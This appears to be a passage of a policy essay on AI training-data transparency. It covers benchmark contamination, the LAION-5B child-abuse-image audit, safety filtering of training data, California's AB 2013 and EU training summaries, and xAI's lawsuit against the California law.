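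The percentage of a benchmark found in training data can be a misleading measure of contamination. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test material. For one benchmark, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, they found 53.6 per cent of the sentences but only 1.8 per cent of the questions. The sentences came from Wikipedia, so a model could have read them without seeing the test. For another benchmark, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, they found 15.5 per cent of the correct summaries. This result is more worrying, despite the lower percentage, because a model could copy the answers. Exact matching also misses translated or reworded questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that developers measure overlap in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

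Auditors have some ways to work without the training data. They can give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes the rest, but a developer could train the model not to. They can also write new questions or keep questions secret. These are better tests of a model's abilities, but new questions become less useful once later models train on them, and secret questions require everyone to trust whoever holds them. None of these methods shows how far to trust the scores that developers have already published.

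### Safety

LAION-5B, the image collection that the Assembly committee cited in support of AB 2013, contains more than five billion links to web images, each with a description. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. According to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the descriptions alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in September 2023.

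Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. He also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find uncatalogued material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected entries (404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*).

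LAION, the non-profit that made the collection, described its filters for this kind of material in a 2021 announcement, which it cites in its account of the clean-up (LAION, 2024). The description may well have been accurate, but the filters did not catch everything. A developer relying on that description could have truthfully written in an AB 2013 summary that LAION had filtered the images for safety, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

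Developers can be wrong about other items in the same way. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. C4's developers could have said in good faith that the dataset contained no synthetic data, even though machines had translated some of its text.

Dodge and Thiel could find these problems because both collections were open. The C4 auditors learned from the documentation which filter to examine, but they still had to count the documents it removed. Thiel got even the first clue about LAION-5B from the data. If a company had kept the same images private and published only a summary, Thiel could not have run the audit.

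The LAION clean-up suggests how outsiders might check private data for known abuse images. LAION compared fingerprints of its images with lists of about 16 million from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, without opening any of them. This amounts to membership access, because each comparison shows whether a particular image is in the data. A company could let a child protection organisation run the same comparison without publishing anything else. The method finds only images that somebody has already catalogued, so it could not replace the rest of Thiel's audit.

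CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* similarly argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it.

There is good evidence that removing dangerous material from training data works. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, after filtering texts about biology with possible uses in weapons out of the data for some of them. The filtered models performed much worse on those topics and as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They still performed poorly on those topics after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as safeguards added after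 the main training did, and it took less than one per cent of the computing needed for training.

It is less clear whether filtering is the best safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool, so they recommend combining filters with other defences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also favours filtering, because the alternatives are weak, but warns that it is hard to get right when the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, errors and cultural bias as further difficulties. C4's word list is an example of that bias, and an auditor who approved of a strict safety filter might need to check whom it had left out.

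Filtering helped less in an experiment with images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then tested each version, mostly with prompts designed to provoke unsafe output. When 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 26.4 per cent of the generated images were too. When the training set contained no images that their main classifier flagged as unsafe, the figure was still 16.6 per cent. A developer could therefore report truthfully that it had removed all the unsafe images it found and still release a model that generates unsafe images.

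The experiment also shows that an auditor should ask what share of the images is unsafe, because the share mattered more than the count. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2 per cent unsafe output in a collection of one million, but 20.6 per cent in a collection of nearly eight million. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the approximate size of their datasets but not the share of any kind of content.

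CAIDP also claims that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed the data, which is mostly right for closed models. From outside, a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens looks much the same as one that lacks the knowledge to answer it. If the developer has released the model's weights, an auditor can retrain the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and see how quickly the knowledge appears. This is indirect evidence about the data, but arguably closer to what the auditor wants to know.

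AB 2013 would not ensure that an auditor could check the safety filtering of a closed model's data, since "we filtered the data for safety" could be enough to comply. To judge the filter, an auditor would need its rules, its error rates, and samples of what it removed and what it let through. Publishing all of that would be unwise, since an attacker could use a list of the removed documents to find dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters for weapons-related text and child abuse material. If developers adopted them, they could name the filter and setting they used in their data summaries, and an auditor could test that filter without seeing the developer's data.

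## What developers have published, and the dispute over detail

By the end of January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published training data summaries for California. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Goodwin, 2026), many other developers had been waiting for the large companies to publish first and will probably follow their example.

### The California summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers every system the company offers in the state. Anthropic's summary is longer and more structured. It covers all Claude models together and, for some details, refers readers to the system card, a report that Anthropic publishes with each model. The table compares OpenAI's answers with the Anthropic answers that Johnston quotes and criticises in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure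 AI-generated?*

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic, as quoted by Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, third parties, users, trainers, researchers and synthetic data | Public data, third parties, labelling services, users who opted in and internal generation |
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |
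| Aggregate consumer information | "may include" it | May include it "to the extent such information is present" |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model; see the system card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

A customer who concluded from the two sizes that OpenAI uses about a thousand times as much data as Anthropic would almost certainly be wrong. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Johnston thinks "billions" understates Anthropic's total by a factor of at least 10,000. Anthropic's answer could still be literally true, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion. AB 2013 does not limit how wide a developer's range can be.

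The answers on consumer information are even less useful. The law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include it, but Anthropic said only that its datasets "may", which doesn't answer the question. Johnston points out that anyone could have said the same before Anthropic published its disclosure. Google disclosed a little more. Shen and colleagues quote its statement that some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", although "and/or" leaves unclear whether it means one or both.

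Johnston followed Anthropic's reference to its system cards and opened the one for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. It gave neither the data collection period nor the date of first use. OpenAI did give a year for first use, but it had trained its early GPT models on BookCorpus before 2021, so the date presumably covers only the systems the law applies to.

None of the three companies gives separate answers for each dataset, and neither OpenAI nor Google gives them for each model. Google's statement covers products from Search and YouTube to Pixel phones and Gemini. Such broad statements make the duty to publish again after a substantial modification nearly pointless. OpenAI, for example, could add a huge new source to its next model's training data without changing its statement, as long as the source fits under "publicly available data".

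Readers can learn more about Anthropic's data from a lawsuit than from the company's California summary. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not (summarised in Kochetkov (2026), *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Johnston found that the summary did not specifically mention the pirated books or the printed books that Anthropic had set out to buy and scan. Johnston concedes that Anthropic could defend the omission by pointing to the law's phrase "high-level summary".

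Johnston also ran Anthropic's document through an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions in a datasheet to make the people answering them think about their data, but Johnston doubts that writing this summary taught Anthropic anything about its own data. Johnston still thinks the summary may be the best of the group, and describes the California summaries from OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, as similarly vague.

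### What companies disclosed before the law

Developers were already vague about their training data shortly before AB 2013 took effect, when *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of the indicators were about data, including whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its benchmarks.

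The fall is partly due to a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies had stopped disclosing information they disclosed a year earlier, and fewer took part. Of the companies contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95 and xAI a score of 14, so secrecy about data is at least partly a choice. It also reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for transparency about the resources behind their models, such as data and computing. This gap may be partly because a business customer, such as a bank, can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers. Consumers, for whom Irwin wrote AB 2013, don't have that leverage.

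### Why a vague answer is the safe one

Shen and colleagues doubt that AB 2013 will change this. No agency is specifically assigned to enforce it, and there is no standard form to check a summary against. California's attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which has penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If a missing summary counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $2,500, but if it counted as one for each of a million users, OpenAI could owe up to $2.5 billion.

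Private lawsuits are also difficult. A novelist whose book is in the training data would have to show that the developer's failure to disclose it cost her money, which is much harder than showing that the training itself harmed her. She could win a court order making the developer publish, or the return of her money, but not the penalty. A frank summary could also help her sue for copyright infringement, where the sums are far larger. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

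They see a similar problem with nutrition labels, the model for much of this policy. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Laboratories can at least test food, but outsiders have no comparable way to check most of what a developer writes about its data.

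Even an accurate summary may have little effect. Few consumers will read it, and those who do may have no alternative if every capable model was trained on most of the web. Disclosure rules can also encourage over-reporting. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for reporting too much than too little. For the same reason, an AI developer can safely say that its training data "may include personal information."

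One reply is that consumers don't need to read the summaries. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. Johnston's article is a good example, since Anthropic's reference to its system cards gave Johnston a specific claim to check. But Johnston's strongest points relied on court cases and the published size of Llama 3, so thin summaries are most useful to people who already know something else about the data.

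Another reply is that legislators can start with a weak requirement and strengthen it later. The European Union is an early test because it has a standard form and a named enforcer, both of which California lacks.

### Europe's standard form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier.

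The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | None named |
| Period of web crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
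| Commercial licences from rights holders | "Other": broad partnerships | Yes, for text and images |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | From Grok and other services |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Grok and unnamed others |
| Most relevant domain names crawled | Categories only | Categories only |

This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's California summary because it names at least one dataset and three models that generated training material for this one. The form also makes omissions easier to spot. In the field on illegal content, OpenAI lists digital fingerprint matching, the method Thiel used to find abuse images in LAION-5B. xAI lists filters, keyword rules and classifiers but not fingerprint matching, and a child protection organisation could now ask xAI why.

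Some fields use size bands too broad to distinguish the largest developers. Both companies ticked the highest band for text, images, audio and video, so a reader can't tell 11 trillion tokens from 100 trillion. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) points out that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, comes in dated versions, so nobody can look up which pages a developer used if the developer names the archive without the version.

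The field for domain names should have been the most useful to anyone with a website. OpenAI filled it with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", and xAI gave almost the same categories in the same order. The two companies also used an identical sentence to describe the languages in their data. One may have copied the other, as Pushkarna and colleagues had seen busy teams do with data cards, or both may have borrowed from a third document. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

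AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks these documents, has since found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Four of the 46 are IBM's, despite its record score on the Transparency Index. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Grok 4.5's a C for both. The top grades went mostly to smaller developers such as Pleias, which received an A+ for both on one summary. The AI Office is investigating compliance. If it has to rule on whether a category counts as a domain name, its decisions will matter more than the wording of the form.

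Even these summaries let outsiders, such as journalists, find discrepancies and ask about them. OpenAI stated in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its European summary it dates its crawled data from 2013, two years before the company existed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document. The most likely explanation is that someone else captured the oldest pages and OpenAI obtained them later.

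### Asking about a single work

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries should help copyright holders exercise their rights. Kochetkov notes that the summaries are the only routine source of information on whether a developer respected a rights holder's refusal to let it use her work. But a photographer who reads that a company crawled "community sites" cannot tell from this whether it has her pictures.

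The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a more direct approach to copyrighted material in generative AI training data. It would mainly have let copyright owners ask a developer whether a particular work was in the data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers could not comply. The objection is convincing if a developer has to identify every copyrighted work in its data, because copyright begins when somebody creates a work and so covers countless blog posts and photographs that appear in no register. It is much less convincing if the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. That search would be possible, though imperfect and costly, like any form of membership access.

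A copyright owner who learns that a company trained on her work can do little about it if the training was lawful. American courts have reached different results on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In 2025, the *Bartz* court accepted that defence for lawfully obtained books, while the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected it.

### xAI's case that a summary reveals too much

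xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes an example from the complaint. If OpenAI discovered that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and xAI would do the same in reverse.

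According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI argued on constitutional grounds that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that terms such as "high-level summary" and "dataset" were too vague for a company to know what it had to publish.

The example about OpenAI is plausible for a dataset that anyone can buy or copy, but only if xAI has to name it. A description such as "data from third parties" would not tell a rival which dataset to acquire. The trade secret claim therefore depends on reading the law as requiring developers to name datasets, while the vagueness claim is that nobody can tell what the law requires. Both claims can hold if a company unsure of the law would disclose too much to be safe. The summaries published so far suggest the opposite, since companies that were unsure how much to disclose have disclosed very little.

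Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But he found that xAI had made broad claims about the importance of data without identifying specific harms, and had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'. He also agreed with the state that disclosure could help consumers evaluate AI systems. xAI could still return with better evidence about a particular dataset.

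xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports the filing). Bonta replied that the law covers "important factual information that will help consumers decide" which model to use, and is therefore an ordinary regulation of commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control information about how AI systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly and help people choose as consumers and citizens.

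Whether the summaries are useful also matters legally. xAI wants the courts to apply a test under which the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, so California benefits if the summaries help consumers. Yet someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would learn from them that both companies use public, third-party and user data. More detail would strengthen both Bonta's argument about consumers and xAI's argument about trade secrets. Shen and colleagues observe that xAI, in its complaint, questions what consumers would gain from the information. Their own criticism is similar, but they want better disclosure, while xAI wants none.

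xAI's European summary for Grok 4.5, published while the appeal was pending, bears on how much harm a summary does. In it, xAI disclosed its crawling dates, its use of licensed text and images, and its use of conversations with Grok. These overlap with several of the items in AB 2013, so it is hard to believe that disclosure at this level would destroy the company's trade secrets. But xAI named no outside dataset and no website, and its summary is therefore no evidence of what a rival could do with a list of them.
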